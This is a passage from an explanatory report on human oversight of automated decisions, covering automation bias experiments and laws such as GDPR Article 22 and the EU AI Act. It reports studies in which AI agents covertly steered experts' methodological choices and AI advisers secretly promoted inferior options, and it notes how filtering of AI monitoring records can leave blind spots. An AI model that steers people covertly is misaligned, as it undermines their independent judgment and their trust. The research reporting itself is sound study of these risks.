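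To check the software's rejections, the recruiter could read 50 rejected files, chosen at random and mixed in with the shortlist, with the scores hidden so that they don't influence the reading. If three of the 50 deserve an interview, the software has probably rejected dozens of suitable people. Finding none is less informative, because about 54 of the 950 rejected applicants could still be suitable. But if the employer repeats the check for 20 similar vacancies and finds none in 1,000 files, the software is probably rejecting fewer than three suitable people per vacancy.

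Another option is to review borderline cases, such as the applicants ranked 51 to 100. They are the most likely to have missed the shortlist because of a small error, so an hour spent reading their applications should find more wrongly rejected applicants than an hour spent on a random sample. But this review will miss a systematic fault. If the software treats a three-year career break as a lack of experience, it may rank a strong applicant 800th, and only a random sample or an appeal would find that person.

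Appeals let applicants point out what the software has misread, using information that neither it nor the recruiter has. If 5 per cent of the 950 rejected applicants appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, the recruiter would need about eight hours. Applicants would have to learn that software had rejected them, and roughly why, before the employer filled the job. Appeals also favour confident people, so they can't replace sampling.

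In each of these designs, the recruiter can add someone to the shortlist. A mistaken addition wastes one interview, while a mistaken exception at the final stage can make the employer miss a good hire. The evidence from Hoffman and colleagues is therefore a reason to limit or track exceptions when managers choose whom to hire, but not a reason to stop recruiters from shortlisting applicants whom the software has ranked too low.

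## Does a person with the last word catch the machine's mistakes?

Having the last word allows a person to correct a machine's wrong answer but also to spoil a right one, as Hoffman's hiring managers did. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *k* the fraction of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the fraction of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

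*m*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *m*)*w*

so the review reduces errors only if

*k*·*m* > *w*(1 − *m*)

The more accurate the machine, the fewer of its correct answers a reviewer can overturn before the review adds more errors than it removes. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the machine's errors. If the machine errs in 10 per cent of cases, the review helps as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than about one in 18 correct answers. If the machine errs in 1 per cent, the limit is about one in 200.

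### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means failing to check the evidence behind the machine's output, as when a loan officer with emails to answer stops opening the file behind each score. An officer with automation bias opens the file but gives the other evidence too little weight, approving the loan because the score is high even after noticing that the payslips contradict the stated income.

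Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation bias can lead a person to do nothing about a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong instruction from the machine. The two overlap, since a person who trusts the machine's answer has less reason to look for evidence against it, and experts are prone to both.

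Steady performance encourages complacency. In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simple simulator while automation watched the engines. The volunteers caught 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of them.

Rare errors are harder to spot, even when no machine is involved. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

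People who check the output of reliable software also get little practice at finding errors. If the software errs once in 1,000 files and an officer handles 90 a day, an error reaches the officer about every 11 working days. An officer who reads only one file in ten properly will find an error about every five months. It is natural to relax when errors turn up so rarely, but their rarity doesn't show how much harm the next one could do.

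### Better in routine, worse in a breakdown

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They rated automation as higher if it did a larger share of one stage of the work or extended to a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

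More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34) and with a poorer grasp of the situation (−0.29). The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments that compared help with analysis against help with choosing an action (0.68 and −0.90). Apparently only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weakly supported. It is still consistent with the idea that people stay aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves.

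Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning distrust such data because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from laboratory studies. The trade-off is still a reason to ask what happens when the machine fails as well as when it works, since an average over both can look excellent even if the results during failures are poor.

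### Doctors with a failing assistant

Sánchez recounts an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

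In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made an AI deteriorate while people were using it. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but it correctly classified nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

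The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent to 58 per cent. Half of them had classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and those first answers did not become less accurate, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last ten recordings, every switch to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Afterwards, only six participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Participants' confidence in their unaided answers had dropped faster than their trust in the AI.

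The participants did not help when the AI worked well either. On the first ten sounds it scored 90 per cent and they scored 81, so they rejected at least one in eleven of its correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest judging oversight by whether the pair does better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The pair failed one of these tests in each phase of the experiment.

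Real faults are usually subtler than an AI that is wrong every time, so they might be harder to notice. But the participants had only a recording, whereas a doctor with a patient in the room could have taken the pulse, asked about breathlessness or ordered a scan.

### When either answer is defensible

Many expert decisions have no single right answer, and in those a reviewer can hand over authority to the machine without missing any error. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* for Anthropic, which makes the AI agent they used. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, had to estimate whether an advice programme had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive, then recommend expanding or ending it.

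The experts faced four choices of method. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly pointed the other way (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

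The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. That option was chosen by coin toss, so they would have agreed with it about half the time if the agent had had no influence. The result is what one would expect if the agent decided 72 per cent of the choices and the analysts decided the other 28 per cent themselves, agreeing with the agent in half of those. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent opposed them than when it agreed.

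The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but its effect was smaller and could be due to chance. However, in an analysis the researchers had not planned, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The analysts therefore still made the final recommendation, but they left much of what determined it to the agent.

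In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), experts hardly noticed the agent's influence on their recommendations. More than half said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. The paper contrasts this with the usual assumption that the agent does the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions.

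None of this proves that the analysts did bad work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. A defensible preference does no harm when one analyst follows it, but if a thousand do, they could produce an apparent consensus that nobody reached independently, which is another form of the problem of connected errors.

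Advice can also move people towards plainly worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people considered everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. Some of the AI advisers were secretly set up to promote an inferior option. They shifted preferences towards it by as much as 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants still called these advisers helpful.

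### Overruling a machine that is right

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second difference was 0.23 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39.

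The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat people working alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. People who know a task well seem to be better at telling when the machine is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks.

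Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found a similar split among American judges who decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. Software recommended release or detention, and judges could override it. Nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to estimate it. When judges overrode the software, 90 per cent of them did worse than the software would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat it on accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make more use of relevant facts that the software lacked, and to react less to dramatic ones.

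People can also fail to use good advice from a machine. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that identifies a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The software detected all 100 severe cases in a set of 200 scans. Five cardiologists diagnosed the disease no more often with its results than without them, although they agreed with one another more, worked faster and improved their referrals for further tests.

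### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

The best evidence that people at work can catch a machine's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has shown the screener a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. A technical fault that went unnoticed for a time caused the software to miscalculate some scores.

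Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and found that screeners had followed the displayed score less often when it was wrong. This held even for very high scores, where screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

The screeners had advantages that the doctors with headphones lacked. They had listened to the caller and could look up the family's history, so a wrong score conflicted with something they knew. They had also done the job before the software arrived. The study shows that automation bias isn't inevitable, though the screeners missed some wrong scores and the study doesn't establish that their decisions were right for the children. Together with the bail study, it suggests that overrides are most useful when they are based on information the machine didn't have.

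The ability to catch a machine's mistakes isn't the same as seniority or technical knowledge. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites a study in which a listed price swayed estate agents as much as students when they valued a house, though the estate agents mostly denied it while the students admitted it. Expertise may help more when it changes how people work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who did a data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid answers. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked each one, but they finished less.

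### Do people check harder when more is at stake?

If reviewers checked in proportion to the stakes, weak review would be confined to trivial decisions and would matter little. Few experiments have varied the stakes directly. In one of five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI and accepted fewer of its wrong answers when a correct answer paid more. A maze is a favourable case because anyone can check an answer by tracing the route.

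Much larger payments had less effect on problems that extra effort does not easily solve. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to questions that tend to mislead people. Some of the questions tested anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The students took 40 per cent longer but did only slightly better, or no better. The study did not involve a machine, but a reviewer who has just seen a machine's score has to resist a similar pull.

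Making people answer for their decisions has mixed effects. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors if they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier experiment with airline pilots found no benefit from telling them they would be accountable. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation did check it more, but they may have been more careful anyway.

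Accountability can even encourage reviewers to agree with the software. If a judge releases someone whom the software rated dangerous and that person commits a crime, the judge looks reckless. If the software recommended release, the judge has an excuse. Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky found that recommendations of leniency made judges more lenient in a way that fits this explanation. Higher stakes for the public can therefore make a reviewer check more carefully or want the software's recommendation on file, depending on whether the reviewer is held responsible for the quality of the check or only for the outcome.

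### Changing how people review

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar designs on 199 volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs made volunteers less likely to accept bad advice than simply showing an explanation did, but volunteers liked them less.

The heart-sound trial found no such benefit. On the last ten recordings, participants who judged first scored 52 per cent, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65. With 24 people in each group, the difference may be due to chance, but no result favoured judging first. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore seems to reduce deference in general, which helps only if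 the machine is less accurate than the reviewer thinks.

Explanations have a similar weakness. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people were more likely to accept an AI's answer, even a wrong one, when it came with an explanation, and Vaccaro and her co-authors found no clear benefit from explanations across their 106 experiments. In Vasconcelos's maze experiments, explanations did help when they made checking the answer easier than solving the maze unaided. For example, a loan officer can't check "poor credit history", but can compare "missed payment on 4 March, 310 euros" with a bank statement in a minute.

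Warnings are easy to give but probably do little. Requarth describes an experiment in which biased autocomplete suggestions changed people's beliefs about subjects such as the death penalty. Telling people about the bias, before or afterwards, did not prevent the change. IT之家 reports that for choices without a right answer, Anthropic's researchers suggest that the agent give the best case for both options or ask for the user's opinion before offering its own.

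Reviewers also need time and the power to refuse. From 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They had little time, and some feared trouble with their superiors. A low override rate doesn't prove that review is a formality, because the software may be right, but when the rate is this low, someone should check a sample of the results that clerks left unchanged.

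### Changing what people review

An organisation can plant errors so that reviewers see them more often, and could also use the planted errors as a basis for reviewers' pay. Airport scanners already insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and alert the screener immediately after a miss. If one file in 20 contained a planted error, an officer who checks 90 files a day would see four or five a day, compared with one real error every 11 days. Wolfe's team found that short sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses afterwards. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey found that students who saw the software make wrong diagnoses during training later checked it more thoroughly, though still not completely. The organisation must remove each planted error before anyone acts on it, which is easier with a loan than with an intravenous drip.

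Handing the whole task back to the person from time to time has a similar effect. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as an established finding and reproduces it in a simulated neural network. It also reproduces the harm done when a machine's reliability never varies.

Reviewing fewer files can also catch more errors. An officer who reads 90 files in a day spends five minutes on each, but could spend more than 22 minutes on each if there were only 20. If the officer catches 20 per cent of errors at the faster pace and 70 per cent at the slower one, reviewing 20 files catches more errors as long as those files contain more than two-sevenths of the errors in all 90.

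Which mistakes people can catch then depends on who picks the 20. At AI companies, other AI systems largely make that choice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's figures that the company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, after further automatic filtering. However carefully people read those 50, they may never see a kind of error that the filter ignores. Including some records at random would give them a chance to see it.

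Some faults are easier to find by counting errors than by judging individual cases. If the heart-sound AI had been 96 per cent accurate, it would have made four or more errors in ten recordings only about once in 2,300 sets of ten. A hospital that checked the AI's results against the confirmed diagnoses of ten patients would have had strong evidence of a fault by the second stage, when most of the participants suspected nothing. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and manufacturers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice such changes.

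### Losing the skill to disagree

Every remedy so far assumes that the reviewer could do the task alone. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice people need to keep that ability, but leaves them the cases the machine cannot handle, which require the most skill.

The clearest measurement comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced software for spotting growths. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was not randomised, so a busier schedule or different patients may explain part of the drop.

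In the trial described earlier, similar software raised detection by about 14 percentage points while it was on. If a clinic gained 14 points with the software on and lost 6 with it off, its overall detection would fall only if the software were off for more than about 70 per cent of examinations. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different clinics, but it suggests that loss of skill is a weak argument against using the software and a stronger one against relying on the same doctors to notice when it fails.

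Some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly still good, but they had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots need these skills to catch an automated system's mistakes.

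Beginners may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with access to an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but in an exam without it they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop in scores.

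Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, similarly propose that doctors with AI stethoscopes could listen first and then compare what they heard with the machine's interpretation. They argue for this approach but do not measure its effect. Their argument gives hospitals another reason to have doctors judge first, even though doing so did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial. Schlicker and colleagues make the same point, and add that judging first takes more of the doctor's time.

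## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

Few laws reserve a whole class of decisions for people. Most require some human involvement once a decision is significant enough. A person may have to make the final decision, as at Levels III and IV of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, or only respond to a complaint afterwards.

### Europe's ban on purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Ending someone's housing benefit, for example, has a legal effect. The regulation's own examples include automatic refusals of online credit applications and online recruitment without any human intervention.

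Article 22 describes this as a right, but it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, with three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

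Once a decision is above the threshold, the required human involvement does not keep growing with the stakes. In February 2025, the CJEU decided the case of a woman who was refused a phone contract costing 10 euros a month by an Austrian company after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the software had used her data. A refused mortgage would be subject to the same article and exceptions.

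European data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm", because the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic.

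### When a score counts as the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

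The CJEU rejected this defence because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency would not have to explain its reasoning if it had decided nothing, and the bank generally would not have the details to explain it.

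Before the ruling, it was unclear whether a score could be a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The outcome could therefore differ for an agency whose clients give its scores less weight.

A bank can also draw strongly on a low score while often disagreeing with the software. Suppose it receives 100 applications and refuses 19 of the 20 people with low scores, as well as 30 of the 80 with good scores because of their debts or plans. The bank has departed from the score in 31 cases, so its officers can fairly claim to use their judgement. But a low score still led to a refusal 95 per cent of the time, which is the kind of fact the court relied on.

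Under the ruling, legal duties fall on whoever effectively makes the decision, even if someone else has the formal right to make it. The same reasoning could apply to the hiring software that removes 950 of 1,000 applicants before a recruiter reads any applications. In the American lawsuit against it, Workday argues that employers make the decisions, a defence similar to SCHUFA's. However, the CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance on a score counts as strong, and a company that sells scores may not know how each client uses them.

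### Britain allows what Europe restricts

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation can now generally let software make a significant decision alone if it informs the person, lets them respond and contest the decision, and offers human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion.

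The new text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, barely changes the threshold, since a significant decision is still one with a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can further define meaningful involvement by regulation.

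The European and British systems may produce similar results for an ordinary loan, because a European lender that can rely on the contract exception also lets software decide and reconsiders the decision on request. The difference matters more where there is no contract, consent or authorising law, because a European organisation must then put a person in charge from the start, while a British one can wait for someone to complain. The British approach avoids many unnecessary reviews, but people who do not realise that a decision was wrong will not ask for a review.

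In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by rewriting it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let companies use the contract exception even where a person could make the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would abandon the prohibition. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change.

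EU governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They will now negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 stays as it is until they agree on a change.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act starts from a system's purpose rather than the effect of each decision. It lists high-risk uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A listed system can be exempt if it only does narrow or preparatory work, but not if it profiles people. Because a credit score profiles a person, it could not be exempted as preparatory work.

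Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This resembles the common rule that human control should grow with the stakes, but the Act has no points system like Canada's to show how much oversight a given risk requires.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that, as appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system can:

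- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

None of these requires a person to approve each decision. A bank could let software decide loan applications while a person monitors it and can step in, an arrangement called "human on the loop". The bank would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, because both laws apply.

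Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose software produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are correct, and each checker accepts 90 per cent of correct matches and 10 per cent of wrong ones. One checker would let through 90 wrong matches, while two would let through nine if their errors were independent, although they would also reject nine more of the correct ones. If both are looking at the same blurred photograph, the second check will catch far fewer of the wrong matches that the first let through.

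EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for police work, migration, asylum and border control if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception covers some of the uses where mistakes are most serious.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to uses on the high-risk list in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. That date covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, they apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the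 postponement.

Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a 2027 hiring tool for years without Article 14 applying to it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### American states and newer Asian laws

California's privacy regulator has one of the more precise definitions of human involvement. From 1 January 2027, its rules on automated decisions will cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. The rules don't apply if a person makes the decision, but that person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. New York's hiring law also exempts employers that leave the decision to a person, but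 it sets no comparable requirements for that person.

A business covered by California's rules must tell people about the software beforehand. It must also let them opt out unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. For hiring, assigning work and some admissions, it can also refuse an opt-out if the software works for its purpose and does not discriminate.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in "consequential" decisions, and to offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, which applies from January 2027 to software that materially influences a consequential decision. People who receive an unfavourable decision can get an explanation, correct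 their data and ask for human review, but companies have to provide the review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

In Asia, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires people to manage and supervise "high-impact" AI in fields that include health care, hiring and loans. The country's privacy law also lets people refuse some fully automated decisions that seriously affect their rights or duties. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires that people be able to supervise high-risk systems and intervene in them. Systems already in use have extra time to comply. Malaysia has been preparing a bill that would also regulate AI by risk.

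| Law | Threshold | Main duty | What a person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effect, decided by software alone | Do not automate without a contract, legal or consent exception | Reconsider on request |
| UK Act of 2025 | Same effects, with no meaningful human involvement | Inform the person and offer safeguards | Reconsider on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use on the high-risk list or in certain regulated products | Make the system possible to oversee | Disregard, reverse or stop |
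| California | Significant decision without qualified human involvement | Give notice and usually an opt-out or appeal | Overturn on appeal, if the business uses that exception |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Software materially influences a consequential decision | Give notice and explain unfavourable decisions | Reconsider where commercially reasonable |

### Decisions that only a person may make

A few narrower laws do reserve decisions for people. Under an EU directive on platform work, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The directive goes further than a right to complain afterwards because, for a courier, losing the account means losing the job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

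Since January 2025, health insurers in California can refuse or delay treatment as medically unnecessary only if a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional makes the decision. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may help with the paperwork and can still approve treatment, so the law reserves for people only the decisions that could harm the patient.

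Even when the law reserves a decision entirely for people, the safeguard can fail if the person deciding hardly looks at the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, using a system that let them spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. If the figures are right, the doctors had formal authority over every refusal but could not have read the files.

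### Do these laws make bad systems look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that most such laws have this problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, others emphasised that officials could disagree with the software, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that all three approaches depended on people catching the software's errors, which most of the evidence suggested they could not do reliably.

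Green argues that ineffective oversight may be worse than none because it makes a flawed system easier to approve. An agency can answer doubts about its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame, even though other people chose the software and set the workload.

In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the defendant, Eric Loomis, could not examine how the company calculated it. The court allowed this partly because judges could disagree with the score, so it would not determine the sentence. The court also required written warnings about the score's limits. But a judge with that discretion and those warnings could still be unable to tell when a score was wrong.

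Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. People could have stopped Robodebt through this kind of scrutiny, which covers the whole system before it affects anyone.

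This proposal suits governments better than companies, which have no obvious body to give democratic approval. It could also delay software that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist, and a public review can be careless too. The evidence about reviewers is also more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, for example, resisted many faulty scores. But they had information the software lacked, and most of these laws do not require organisations to check whether their reviewers have such information.

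### What working oversight would need

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism. Its guidance, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), calls it a mistake to assume that people and machines naturally do better together, or that human oversight can make up for a defective system. The EDPS still thinks oversight can reduce risk, as one safeguard among several, if the person overseeing the system has a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role.

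The AI Act's list covers the means and some of the information that human overseers need, but their freedom to act and their intentions depend largely on their employer. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of the results were lower than teachers had predicted. There was an outside advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

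Article 14 can give a person full authority to reject a discriminatory recommendation, but the person may not use it, or may use it for another purpose. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

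The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, showing them examples of failures in training and protecting them from punishment for overriding the system. It also recommends outside audits of how people use the software. One audit of Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The Polish clerks also rarely changed their software's results, and both findings are reasons to check a sample of cases. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone, which is similar to the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling.

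When there are many decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor accepts that people may have to review only a sample. It warns that sampling usually reveals mistakes only after they have done harm, and may miss a group for whom the software works badly.

The guidance also draws on a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased or careless. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who oversee it, share decisions among several people and publish test results. This is close to Green's institutional oversight, but it does not require democratic approval. Green and the EDPS still differ on what to do when nobody can show that the reviewers help. Green would not let the agency count them as a safeguard. The EDPS sets out conditions for reviewers to be effective, but its guidance is only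 advice and does not stop anyone from using a system that fails to meet them.

Regulators could narrow this gap by testing reviewers directly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that the reviewer has attended a course, while an experiment can measure how many of the system's errors the reviewer catches and how many of its correct answers they wrongly change.

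Experiments must be fairly large to be informative. If a reviewer catches 5 of 10 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 19 to 81 per cent. Catching 50 of 100 narrows the range to about 40 to 60 per cent. The result applies only to similar staff with a similar workload, so a software company cannot run one test for all its customers. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has specified who the overseer should be or how to enforce the requirement. A bank and its software supplier could each assume that the other will run the test, and they have until December 2027 to decide which of them will.

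## How is authority divided with AI agents that take many steps?

Most of the laws above concern a single decision, such as refusing a loan. An AI agent, however, carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. It may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result.

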